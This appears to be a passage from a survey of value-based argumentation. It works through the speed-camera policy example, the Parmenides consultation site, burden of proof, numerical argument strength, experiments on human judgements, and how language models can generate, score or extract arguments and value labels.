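N1 attacks all three arguments for cameras, and N2 attacks both arguments for education. C1 and C2 each attack E1 and E2 and are attacked by them, because they recommend different policies. Question 17 adds three factual objections. The first, that motorists may not slow down, attacks C1, C2 and E2. The second, that slower driving may not reduce deaths, attacks C1. The third, that motorists may slow down after all, attacks C3.

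Atkinson and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks on whether the stated motive is the real one, because these challenge the justification and not the policy. For example, an opponent might say that the Government talks about saving lives but really wants the fines. This kind of attack would be the most important one for an auditor trying to find out which value was behind a decision.

The facts come first. Atkinson and colleagues assume that cameras would make motorists slow down and that slower driving would save lives. This answers the objections to C1, C2 and E2 and eliminates C3. Nothing attacks N1 or N2, so every audience accepts both. The defeat rule then gives four conditions:

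- C1 survives N1 only if life ranks above freedom.
- C2 survives N1 only if compliance ranks above freedom.
- E1 survives N2 only if life ranks above budget.
- E2 survives N2 only if compliance ranks above budget.

Applying them to all 24 orderings of the four values, and then settling the attacks between the surviving proposals, gives these verdicts:

| Ranked first | Ranked second | Number of orderings | Verdict |
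|---|---|---|---|
| budget | life or compliance | 4 | install cameras |
| budget | freedom | 2 | do neither |
| freedom | life or compliance | 4 | educate drivers |
| freedom | budget | 2 | do neither |
| life or compliance | any | 12 | tie between cameras and education |

In the paper's main case, the audience ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance. N2 defeats both arguments for education, and C1 survives, so the Government installs cameras. The cameras do intrude on privacy, but this audience cares more about saving lives, so N1 is overridden.

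The paper also contains a mistake, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon repeat in *Value-based Argumentation*. Both say that an audience with the ranking freedom, budget, life, compliance would choose to educate drivers. But this audience ranks budget above both life and compliance, so N2 defeats E1 and E2. N1 defeats the arguments for cameras, so no policy is left. The stated result requires life to rank above budget, in the order freedom, life, budget, compliance. A program could easily catch this kind of slip, which is easy to make by hand, and that is a good reason to publish the graph and the ranking along with the verdict.

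Half of the orderings end in a tie. When life ranks first, C1 and E1 both survive the objections, and they attack each other with the same value. Bench-Capon's uniqueness theorem excludes this kind of cycle. C2 and E2 cause the same problem when compliance ranks first.

Atkinson and colleagues discuss such a tie, where there is enough money to put life above budget. They lean towards education, because N1 would then no longer have to coexist with an argument for cameras. But N2 would have to coexist with an argument for education, so either choice overrides one objection. Their reasoning works if having more money means that education no longer demotes the budget, since N2 would then disappear. Otherwise, the natural tie-breaker is which objection matters less to the audience. Someone who ranks freedom above budget should choose education, and someone with the opposite preference should choose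 cameras. The defeat rule cannot break the tie this way, because it compares the values of two arguments only when one attacks the other, and N1 and N2 don't attack each other.

The outcome also depends on the factual assumptions. If motorists would keep speeding, C1, C2 and E2 are defeated and C3 is reinstated. An audience with the ranking from the main case would still install cameras, but now for the fines, and no lives would be saved. With the ranking life, budget, freedom, C3 and E1 both survive, so the audience accepts an argument for cameras and an argument for education, although the Government can choose only one. The published list of attacks contains none between C3 and E1. A program that added attacks between all arguments for different policies would have included one.

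### Parmenides

In *PARMENIDES*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) describe a website for the public that uses the five-part scheme without showing it. They had earlier written a program in which two people argued by choosing formal moves, but casual users found it too hard. It offered 34 ways to attack a proposal, and picking the right one was almost as difficult as wording the objection clearly in English.

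Parmenides mostly asks people to agree or disagree. Its first example was the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Visitors read a short justification and could either accept it or go through a series of screens:

1. Are these values worth promoting?
2. Would the expected consequences promote them, or would something else about the invasion undermine them?
3. Would an invasion have those consequences?
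4. Could another action achieve the same thing?
5. Is the description of the current situation correct?

On some screens, visitors could answer "not applicable". For example, somebody who thought Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction could not sensibly say whether an invasion would remove them. At the end, visitors could set out their own proposal in the same form.

The system helps the Government by showing which step of the argument people reject. Some opponents of invading Iraq doubted that Saddam Hussein had the weapons, others thought he would disarm without an invasion, and others thought he would never use them. A petition would count them all as opposed. The Government could answer the first group with evidence about the weapons, but that evidence would not persuade the others. Bench-Capon and Atkinson report that later versions counted how many people agreed with each step, and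 that the developers also tried the system on fox hunting and speed cameras.

The design has some gaps. A visitor who rejects all the values goes straight to the exit, so the system doesn't record whether they also dispute the facts. Visitors can say whether each value is worth promoting, but not how they rank the values. Most people would say yes to both saving lives and protecting privacy, so their answers wouldn't show which they rank higher, and the speed-camera graph depends on that ranking. A visitor's preferred alternative gives a clue, but several rankings may fit the same choice. Atkinson and colleagues say they are satisfied that the public can use the site, but they give no results from a user trial.

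A later system, the Critique Tool, reverses the roles. As Atkinson and Wyner explain, a citizen builds a proposal from menus and the program raises critical questions about it. The nine questions about the model become useful here because the citizen's beliefs may differ from those in the database. The database represents the Government's view, so the program can show that a citizen disagrees with the Government about the effect of cameras, but not which of them is right.

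### Who has to answer

Suppose a critic asks whether there is any alternative to speed cameras, and the minister says she can't think of one. Has she answered the question, or does she have to prove that no alternative exists?

Walton originally held that asking an appropriate question was enough to shift the burden of proof back to the person making the argument. Later work on arguments from expert opinion limited this to questions that challenge something the argument assumes. A questioner who alleges that something is wrong needs evidence for the allegation.

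Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, try this test on practical reasoning and find that it does not sort the questions, because every question matches a stated premise in their version of the scheme, yet people can still ask any of them as an objection. They conclude that the burden depends on how the critic asks. In the weak sense, the critic is only probing, so the minister's brief answer restores her argument and the critic must then name an alternative. In the strong sense, the critic implies that an alternative exists and must name it from the start.

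This is a reasonable compromise, because each of the simpler rules is easy to abuse. If bare questions always had to be answered with proof, a hostile critic could block any proposal just by asking them. If critics always needed evidence, a minister could avoid challenge when only her department holds the relevant information. Critics still face this second problem under Walton and Godden's rule, since they have to show that an answer is inadequate. The person proposing a policy may also have a burden of proof before anyone asks a question. Godden and Wells (2022) argue that even someone who only suggests an action has to show that it is possible.

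An argumentation framework contains only arguments, so it cannot represent a question asked in the weak sense. In the speed-camera graph, "might motorists keep speeding?" becomes an objection with the value of fact. Although this objection states only a possibility, it defeats C1, C2 and E2 for every audience unless someone answers it. Drawing the graph this way therefore puts the burden of answering it on the Government. Atkinson and colleagues then remove that burden by assuming, "in default of anything better", that motorists will slow down.

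### Whether a list of questions can be complete

Answering every question on a list does not guarantee that an argument is good. Walton and Godden say that other considerations may still count against it, and that new information can always reopen the matter. In practice, questioning stops when one side cannot meet its burden of proof.

The history of this scheme supports them. Even the list of seventeen questions had a large gap, because the original scheme considers only the state immediately after the action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon had to add schemes for longer-term effects in *Taking the Long View*. In their version of an old puzzle, a farmer has to row a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river, one at a time. He can solve it by looking one step ahead and choosing the move with the best value labels each time. But the labels count any return to an earlier position as a loss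 of progress, so some of the planning is already built into them. A government deciding whether to install cameras has no such labels for what motorists will do in five years.

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, points out that Walton abstracted his schemes from groups of similar arguments. This shows that people often argue in these ways but does not show that they are right to. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer goes further and judges many of the schemes fallacious as ways of reaching justified beliefs.

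A program can still be complete in a narrower sense, by finding every argument and objection that follows from a given model. *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* shows the limits of such completeness with a proposal to abolish speed limits. This would improve compliance at once, because there would be no limits to break, and it would keep privacy safe. The model did not include this option among the Government's actions, so no search of the model would have found it.

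## Several values, degrees of strength and changing circumstances

In the speed-camera graph, C1 supports cameras because they save lives, and C2 supports them because they make people obey the law. A VAF needs both arguments because it allows each only one value. The privacy objection, N1, attacks each argument separately. An audience that ranks freedom first rejects both, even if it thinks saving lives and enforcing the law would together justify the intrusion.

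If one argument can have several values, a ranking of the values no longer determines which argument is preferred. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, treat "life matters more than freedom" as a comparison between the set of arguments that promote life and the set that promote freedom. They then have to derive preferences between single arguments from this comparison. On the strictest reading, every argument in the first set is preferred to every argument in the second. This fails if one argument promotes both values, since it would have to be preferred to itself. Comparing only the best or worst members of each set avoids the problem but leaves many pairs of arguments unranked. Kaci and van der Torre add default assumptions and compute the most likely ordering.

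Bodanza and Freidin (2023), in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, define defeat directly. An attack fails if the attacked argument promotes a value that the audience prefers to every value the attacker promotes. With a complete ranking, this compares only the top value on each side. Merging C1 and C2 would therefore not help, because freedom still outranks both life and compliance. Their other definition lets values add up:

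strength(X) = Σ v(X) × importance(v)

Here v(X) is the degree to which X promotes value v, and an attack fails if its target is stronger than the attacker. Suppose freedom has importance 6, life 5 and compliance 3, and each argument promotes its values to degree 1. The combined argument for cameras has strength 8, so the attack from N1, which has strength 6, fails.

### Values that filter premises

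ASPIC+ is a widely used system that builds arguments out of premises and rules. One argument can attack another by denying a premise, denying a conclusion or denying that a rule applies. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, use values to decide which premises a person is willing to argue from:

1. For each value, the person sets a limit.
2. The person rates each proposition on each value, or marks it as indifferent.
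3. A proposition passes if no rating falls below its limit.
4. If a proposition fails, the person drops it, along with any defeasible rule that uses it, and adds its negation as a premise.

In one example, a person has limits of 2 and 1 for two values and rates a proposition 3 and 2, so it passes. Another person has limits of 1 and 3 and rates the same proposition 2 and 2. It fails for that person because it must pass on both values, and its rating on the second is below the limit.

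Each person ends up with their own arguments and their own grounded extension, and the group accepts the arguments that appear in every extension. People can accept the same argument for different reasons. Suppose that *a* and *b* both attack *c*, and *c* attacks *d*. One person filters out *b* and uses *a* to dismiss *c*, while the other filters out *a* and uses *b*. Both accept *d*, but the shared set {*d*} is not admissible because it contains neither *a* nor *b*, so it can't defend *d* against *c*.

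The filter can also apply to facts, which is a serious drawback. A motorist who dislikes cameras could drop the premise that slower driving reduces deaths and assert the opposite. Bench-Capon ranked fact above every other value to prevent such wishful thinking. Wallner and colleagues exempt axioms from the filter, so an analyst can protect settled facts, but the filter still applies to contested forecasts. The filter may well describe accurately how people argue, but it is less useful to an auditor because the values stay private and nobody can infer them from the arguments without knowing the ratings and limits.

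### From a ranking to a number

A strict ranking of values ignores how much of each is at stake. If life ranks above freedom, the audience must accept cameras on every street to prevent one death in ten years. Bench-Capon, in *Audiences and Argument Strength*, recognises that degrees matter and that values are only one source of an argument's strength. People also differ in which authorities they trust. A risk-averse person may prefer a certain gain in a lesser value to an uncertain gain in a greater one, and a loss-averse person may care more about protecting a lesser value than promoting a greater one.

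Gradual semantics replace acceptance and rejection with a numerical strength, usually between 0 and 1. Each argument starts with a base score, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. A common rule is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which some systems apply to arguments written by language models. For a claim with base score b:

1. Combine the supporters' strengths as s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, with s = 0 if there are none.
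2. Combine the attackers' strengths into a in the same way.
3. If s ≥ a, the final strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a).
4. If a > s, the final strength is b − b(a − s).

A claim that starts at 0.5, with one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6, ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. If the supporter were at 0.6 and the attacker at 0.8, the claim would end at 0.4. When supporters and attackers have their own supporters and attackers, the calculation starts from the outermost arguments and works inwards.

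This handles the case of the single death. Suppose installing cameras has a base score of 0.5, the argument that they would make people slightly safer scores 0.1, and the argument that they would greatly reduce privacy scores 0.7. Installing cameras then gets a final score of 0.2. If the cameras would save many lives, and that argument scores 0.9, the final score is 0.6.

Numerical scores can also break the ties in the speed-camera graph. Suppose an audience ranks life, freedom, budget and compliance in that order, and an analyst scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Cameras and education have the same two supporters, life and compliance, whose scores combine to 0.84. Cameras face the freedom objection and end at 0.62, while education faces the budget objection and ends at 0.72. Education wins because the objection to it matters less to this audience, a difference the defeat rule could not use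 to break the tie.

But the ranking did not supply those scores. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, study how to derive base scores from a ranking. In their example, a robot feeding a patient must choose a slow or a fast pace. Under a different gradual rule, it chooses the fast pace by 0.505 to 0.5 when all the arguments have equal base scores. When the scores put safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, it chooses the slow pace by 0.54 to 0.45.

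The size of the gaps between scores is a design choice. Civit and colleagues let users say that they prefer one argument "much more" than another, and ask how much bigger that gap should be. For three ranked levels between 0.9 and 0.1, equal gaps give scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If users much prefer the top level and the gap below it is three times the other, the scores become 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1.

These choices can reverse a decision even when the order of the values stays the same. Suppose cameras save lives but intrude on privacy and cost money, and the audience ranks life, freedom and budget in that order. If those values score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the two objections combine to 0.55 and cameras end with a score of 0.675. If they score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the objections combine to 0.94 and cameras end with 0.48. If doing nothing scores 0.5, cameras are the better option only under the first set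 of scores.

A single number also doesn't show why an argument is strong. A score of 0.6 could mean a small effect on an important value, a large effect on a minor one, or a doubtful prediction about either. Bench-Capon adds that any single set of weights fits only one audience in one context, since people often reorder their values. Nor does the final score show which arguments were overridden. Anyone who uses numbers should therefore record importance and degree separately, as Bodanza and Freidin's formula does. Another option is keeping the ranking but splitting the values by degree, so that "many lives" ranks above privacy and "a slight reduction in risk" ranks below it.

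### Deleting or reversing a failed attack

Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, object to deleting failed attacks. In their example, an expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old says that Stradivari did not make it. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the attack fails because the expert's argument is much stronger. Once the attack is deleted, neither argument attacks the other, so the only extension contains both, even though they contradict each other about whether Stradivari made the violin.

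They fix this by reversing the attack, so that the expert's argument defeats the child's and the conflict stays in the graph. Čyras and Toni (2016) also reverse such attacks in *ABA+*, though they note that most systems discard them.

A VAF would not accept both statements about the violin. Both are factual, so they share a value and the child's attack succeeds. That result is no better, but it arises because a VAF has no way to represent expertise. The objection does apply when two arguments with different values reach contradictory conclusions and the analyst has drawn the attack in only one direction.

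Bench-Capon and Atkinson reply that two conflicting arguments can often be good at the same time, so an extension need not be free of conflict. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that reversal treats overridden arguments as defeated. In the speed-camera case, this can change which reasons the audience accepts. The audience in the main case ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance. It sees the intrusion on privacy as "a necessary evil to save lives", but would not accept it just to make people obey the limit. Deletion gives this result, because N1 fails to defeat C1 but still defeats C2. Under reversal, C1 defeats N1, which leaves C2 with no undefeated attacker. The Government would install cameras either way, but under reversal its justification would include a reason that the audience rejects.

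Deletion avoids contradictions only if the analyst draws attacks in both directions between incompatible conclusions, so that one attack remains when the other is deleted. Amgoud and Vesic agree that deletion then causes no trouble, but they reject two-way attacks as a general solution because such attacks produce inconsistencies in systems that generate arguments from logical formulas. An analyst drawing a graph by hand can decide case by case whether to draw attacks both ways.

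### Arguing about the ranking

So far the audience has arrived with its ranking already fixed. Searle thought this unrealistic, because people often work out their preferences while deciding what to do. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, let people argue about preferences by allowing an argument to attack an attack. Their example is a conversation about the weather in London:

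- A: It will be dry, because the BBC forecasts sunshine.
- B: It will be wet, because CNN forecasts rain.
- C: The BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.
- C′: Statistics show that CNN is more accurate.
- E: Statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct.

A and B attack each other. C is a reason to prefer A, so it attacks B's attack on A. C′ likewise favours B and attacks A's attack on B. C and C′ contradict each other, so they also attack each other. E attacks C's attack on C′, so C′ defeats C. A's attack on B then fails, B defeats A, and the speakers should expect rain.

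In the tax dispute, the argument "equality matters more than enterprise" would attack L's attack on R, and the opposite preference would attack R's attack on L. An audience becomes an argument one level up that determines which preference holds, and people can argue about the choice of audience at a further level. Modgil and Bench-Capon show that an ordinary Dung framework can represent all this. They replace each attack A → B with the chain A → "A is not accepted" → "A defeats B" → B, and a preference argument attacks the third link. With ten values, only 90 arguments about pairs are needed, but including every possible audience would add millions more.

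Their method can also show that an argument doesn't depend on a ranking at all. Recall the cycle X → Y → Z → X, where X has the value privacy and the others have the value security. Every audience accepts X, but in earlier dialogue games a speaker could defend it against Z only by claiming that privacy matters more. In the new game, which Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate with life and property, the exchange goes like this:

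1. The speaker puts forward X, and the opponent attacks it with Z.
2. The speaker claims that privacy matters more than security. The opponent claims the reverse.
3. The speaker withdraws the claim and points out that Y defeats Z.
4. The opponent could answer that X defeats Y, but not after claiming that security matters more than privacy.

The speaker wins without committing to a ranking. This could be useful in an AI debate, where a judge would want to know whether a ranking is needed before hearing arguments about which ranking is right. If one is needed, arguing about it may only move the disagreement to a higher level. Two audience arguments that attack each other, with no basis for preferring either, give two preferred extensions, as R and L did.

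Preferences can also depend on circumstances. *CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, gives the example of a garden sprinkler that normally puts watering the garden above saving water. In their system, a context is a set of conditions together with changes to the model, which can add or remove values, options and priorities. A drought context, for instance, could put saving water first. If two active contexts conflict, the more specific one takes precedence, so a context for newly planted seedlings during a drought could put watering first again. But if one context is for droughts and another is for seedlings, neither is more specific, and the definition for combining contexts does not cover the conflict.

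### Disagreement about what promotes a value

Two people can agree on a ranking of values and still disagree about whether a particular fact promotes or threatens one of them. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) treats that disagreement as a question for further argument. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) instead lets each person rate the fact for themselves. It draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an action is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject its principles. People may object only on their own behalf, and only with reasons that anyone in a similar position could give.

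The framework uses the ratings and limits from Wallner and colleagues but checks each value separately, so a fact that fails on one value can still provide a reason under another. It also puts everyone's arguments into one framework. In the main example, where all the limits are 2, a home assistant has to decide whether to tell someone that their partner has secretly smoked a cigarette.

| Rating of the secret | Smoker | Partner |
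|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

For privacy, only the smoker's rating reaches the limit. Both people's ratings for autonomy reach it, but only the person who would receive the information can use autonomy as a reason for disclosure. The smoker's argument for silence has weight 3 and the partner's argument for disclosure has weight 2, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, the privacy argument would fail whatever its weight. The framework compares how strongly each person is affected, so nobody has to rank privacy against autonomy in general.

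Marcos-Vidal and colleagues defend this comparison with the case of a driverless car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The car might reach no decision if it accepted only what both the pedestrian and the owner accept, but it would swerve if it compared their reasons.

The comparison assumes that one person's 3 means more than another person's 2, which is hard to establish when people rate themselves. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their ratings to win, and expect designers to usually assign the weights or infer them from context. The assistant's verdict would then depend on the designers' view of how much each person minds.

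The number of people makes no difference either, because Scanlon's theory does not allow objections to be added together. One person's reason with a weight of 3 defeats a thousand other people's reasons with a weight of 2. This stops many trivial complaints from outweighing a life, but it is much less attractive when the weights are close. DF-QuAD tends to do the opposite, since five attackers with a strength of only 0.2 each combine to 0.67. Choosing between these rules is a moral decision, and a designer should state it openly.

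### Whether people judge arguments this way

Bodanza and Freidin ran four experiments with university students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, who had no background in logic or argumentation theory. The first two, with 64 and 62 participants, used the case of Hal and Carla, with Hal renamed Martina. Participants read arguments A to D, said which values each promoted and how much those values mattered, marked which arguments defeated which, and chose the winners. The third experiment had 56 participants and used two arguments about a criminal trial.

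The table compares three ways of predicting each participant's choices from their other answers. The "values only" method accepts the arguments that promote a participant's preferred value, even if other arguments attack them.

| Experiment | VAF | Dung's framework | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (insulin) | 69.6% | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| 2 (insulin) | 69.4% | 68.5% | 62.9% |
| 3 (trial) | 49.1% | 44.6% | 59.8% |

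Bodanza and Freidin conclude that people mostly accept arguments for the values they care about, regardless of the attacks. The insulin experiments are weak evidence for this, because the confidence intervals overlap in the first and the VAF did better than values alone in the second. The percentages also appear to count each argument separately. If so, predicting that everyone would accept A and C and reject B and D would have been right 75% of the time in the first experiment and 73.5% in the second, which is better than every method in the table.

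These experiments show that people may disagree with the analyst's graph. Bench-Capon assigned the value of property to C, the argument that Martina may take the insulin if she replaces it. In the first experiment, 38% of participants linked C only to life and 31% linked it to both values. Hardly anyone accepted D, the argument that she need not replace the insulin (1% and 4%). In the second experiment, 19 participants added their own arguments or comments, and 11 of them opposed D or its conclusion. One pointed out that Carla might run out of insulin too, a point similar to Bench-Capon's argument F.

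The trial experiment is a better test of overridden arguments. Argument A was that X should be convicted because the evidence showed he was guilty. The reply, argument B, was that the evidence was obtained illegally and so could not be used to convict him. In a VAF nothing attacks B, so every audience should accept it, but 45% of participants chose only A as the winner, 27% chose only B and 14% chose both. Of the nine participants who labelled the values as expected and ranked evidence above legality, eight chose only A, whereas a VAF predicts that they would choose both.

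Bodanza and Freidin had predicted this, on the hypothesis that a conflict persists even when the attack fails. They report that the hypothesis was right for 85% of the 27 relevant participants, against 22% for the VAF. But the 85% includes anyone who accepted at most one argument. Thirteen of the 27 (48%) made exactly the choices that the hypothesis predicts, about twice the VAF's score.

They suggest that a reversed attack might describe people's judgements better. That is plausible for this example, because a court cannot convict X on evidence it may not use. But this does not show that people would reject an objection that only describes a drawback, such as the loss of privacy from cameras. People were also asked which argument won, and someone who overrides an objection could think it is good and still not call it the winner. A fairer test would have separate questions about whether the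 objection is true, whether it matters and whether it changes the decision.

The fourth experiment gave 74 participants three arguments about another trial: some evidence supported one conclusion, further evidence reversed it, and the further evidence had been obtained illegally. Nobody chose exactly the set that a VAF predicts, but that set always contained two arguments and most participants named only one winner. When Bodanza and Freidin counted any argument from the predicted set as a success, the VAF's predictions were correct about 35% of the time, while predictions from values alone were correct about 77% or 64% of the time, depending on the order of presentation.

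Each participant saw two versions of the trial, one starting with an argument for acquittal and the other with an argument for conviction. Both versions had the same structure and values, but 15 of the 74 participants changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality. The changes tended to favour the defendant, although the differences in which arguments people accepted were not statistically significant. A ranking collected from a person for one case may therefore not match the one they would use in the next.

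## Getting arguments and value labels from a language model

Researchers drew the graphs for Hal and Carla and for the speed cameras by hand, which is too slow for a model that answers millions of questions. Software can produce a graph either by extracting the arguments, attacks and values from an answer the model has already written, or by prompting the model for arguments and using a fixed rule to compute the answer from them.

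An argument graph extracted from text describes that text, which may not show what produced the model's answer. If the answer is instead computed from the graph, it does follow from the graph, but it is the answer of a new system built around the model. An auditor therefore learns little from it about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Computing the answer from the arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, present a system called ArgLLM, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. It judges whether a claim is true:

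1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. A separate prompt asks the model how valid each argument is, from 0% to 100%.
3. The DF-QuAD rule combines these scores, and the claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

When asked directly whether Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the model Mixtral answered no. Inside ArgLLM, it scored a supporting argument 0.85 and an attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75, which changed the answer to yes. The two arguments don't fully account for that score, because under DF-QuAD they would have raised a claim from a neutral 0.5 only to 0.575. The claim must have started at about 0.71. In this version of ArgLLM, the model also assigns the starting score, and nothing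 in the graph explains it.

Without this initial opinion, ArgLLM is less accurate. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly, 83% when ArgLLM used GPT-4o's own starting score, and 74% when it used a neutral one. The arguments alone were a poor substitute for the model's judgement, although newer models may write better arguments.

The main benefit is that people can correct the result. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding a new one, never lowers the claim's final strength, and that the same changes on the other side never raise it. In one example, ArgLLM wrongly judged a claim false, and lowering the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the answer to true. But a correction may have no effect, because under DF-QuAD, once one attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers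 make no difference.

ArgLLM scores its arguments but does not give them value labels, so it suits factual claims better than policy questions. People on both sides of the speed-camera dispute could agree that the privacy objection is valid, so a validity score would not show how much it matters to them. A designer could also prompt the model to name the value each argument promotes, then use the user's ranking of those values to determine which attacks succeed.

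### Correcting the arguments once for every case

ArgLLM writes new arguments for each question, so a correction to one answer does not carry over to the next. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, which was tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A model read four clinical guidelines and built a general graph of arguments for each of nine treatments. Each argument has a condition that determines which patients it applies to. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical brain area or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For a new patient, the model only has to extract facts such as age and tumour location. The software then removes the arguments that don't apply and computes a score for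 each treatment.

The researchers compared these scores with labels based on an oncologist's rules for 360 invented patients. The best version of ArgEval matched 88% of the labels, about the same as a model asked directly, but the worst matched 44%. Dejl and colleagues suggest that results vary so much because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient. Some versions used an argumentation scheme with three critical questions, about contraindications, evidence of benefit and better alternatives. Adding the scheme raised the match rate in six of eight comparisons but lowered it in the other two, once from 85% to 70%.

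To test corrections, the researchers took a version with middling results and looked at one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. They adjusted some scores in one graph and clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract. The match rate across all patients rose from 80% to 88%, though a mistaken correction would affect other patients just as widely. The match rate is a lenient measure, since a neutral score of 0.5 falls on or within the range for every label, but the ranking of treatments also improved slightly.

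ArgEval has no value labels either, but its design would suit them. A city could build general graphs from its surveillance policy, label each argument with a value, and add conditions such as "the camera records faces". An official who found a wrong label could then correct it for all later cases.

### Extracting arguments from finished text

An auditor who wants to study a model's ordinary answers has to use argument mining. The software finds the passages that state a claim or a reason, identifies which ones support or attack others, and assigns values.

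Several 2026 papers measure the first two steps. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel et al., 2026) combines 46 argumentation tasks from earlier research. *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah et al., 2026) uses the official brochures for 53 Swiss referendums, which set out the case for and against each proposal. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell which side an argument is on. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) examines how pairs of passages in student essays are related.

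Most scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the software's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). A perfect score is 1. Macro F1 is the average F1 across labels.

| Task | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the exact argumentative passages in web text | GPT-4.1 | F1 0.21 | Ajjour and colleagues |
| The same | best model trained on the task | F1 0.27 | Ajjour and colleagues |
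| Label passages as claim, premise or neither | GPT-5.4 | macro F1 0.56 | Conrad and colleagues |
| The same | SwissBERT, trained on the task | macro F1 0.86 | Conrad and colleagues |
| Say whether an argument is for or against | GPT-5.2 | 92% correct | Pietroń and colleagues |
| The same, with "no argument" as a third option | GPT-5.2 | 78% correct | Pietroń and colleagues |
| Label a pair as support, attack or neither | Gemini 2.5 models | macro F1 0.59 (attack 0.43) | Baba and Chudziak |
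| Name both the relation and its target | GPT-5.4 | 43% correct | Conrad and colleagues |
| The same | SwissBERT, trained on the task | 49% correct | Conrad and colleagues |

The scores for finding passages understate how well the software does, because a passage counts only if its boundaries match exactly. Under that rule, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, got an F1 of 0.33 on student essays. They got 0.76 on short textbook arguments, where a person did the comparison and ignored small differences in wording. But boundaries sometimes matter. If the software treats "cameras would save lives, at some cost to privacy" as a single passage, it counts the privacy objection as part of the argument for cameras.

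Mistakes in finding the passages also make it harder to link them. When Pirozelli and colleagues gave their system the correct passages from medical abstracts, its F1 for finding links between them rose from 0.21 to 0.52. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026) treats finding the passages as the harder problem and describes relation classification as already fairly effective. The table supports the claim about relation classification only for the simple task of identifying which side an argument is on.

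People find some of these tasks hard too. Twelve people labelled the Swiss brochures, and their agreement was 0.55 for the type of passage and 0.62 for relations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were about whether something was a claim or a premise. These disagreements matter little for a VAF, because an argument in a VAF includes both a claim and its reasons.

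Attacks matter much more, and they are rare in ordinary text. The essays contained only 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs, so the attack score in the table is uncertain. In a simple policy dispute, software can avoid searching for attacks by finding the arguments for and against the policy and treating each drawback as an attack on every argument in favour. The privacy objection attacks the arguments for cameras in this way. This method relies on the task that models do best, but it doesn't work for a reply such as "Carla has plenty of insulin", which answers one particular argument.

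Values are harder to extract because writers often leave them unstated. Even when writers state them, a system not designed to extract values can misclassify them. In one text used by Pirozelli and colleagues, a teacher must pass every student because the college puts its finances ahead of academic merit. The system turned this value ordering into ordinary premises, so nobody could put merit first and recompute the verdict.

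There is less evidence on how accurately software assigns values. In ValueEval, a 2023 competition organised by Johannes Kiesel and colleagues, 39 teams built systems to sort the values behind about 9,000 arguments into 20 categories. The best F1 was 0.87 for arguments about nature but only 0.39 for categories such as hedonism and humility. Current models may well do better, but the gap suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the value.

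### Choosing the list of values

The software also needs a list of values to choose from. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, including security, conformity and self-direction, to describe what motivates people across cultures. *DailyDilemmas* (2024), by Chiu, Jiang and Choi, uses 301 values to cover everyday moral choices. The speed-camera model has four, chosen for that dispute.

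A general list of values can be used to compare answers on different topics, but its categories may not match what is at stake. Schwartz's list has no obvious place for the government's budget, and privacy could go under self-direction or security. A long list allows finer distinctions but is much harder to rank, because four values make 6 pairs, ten make 45 and 301 make 45,150. A long list will probably also include near-synonyms. If the software labels one argument "honesty" and its attacker "truthfulness", the verdict may depend on an arbitrary choice about which ranks higher.

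Merging two values can change the decision. The audience that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, favours installing cameras. Suppose the software uses Schwartz's list and labels both saving lives and protecting privacy as security. The privacy objection, N1, now has the same value as C1, the argument that cameras save lives, so its attack succeeds for every audience. N1 also defeats C2, the argument from compliance, because this audience ranks security above compliance. The cost objection, N2, still defeats both arguments for education. The Government therefore does nothing, even though only the value labels have changed.

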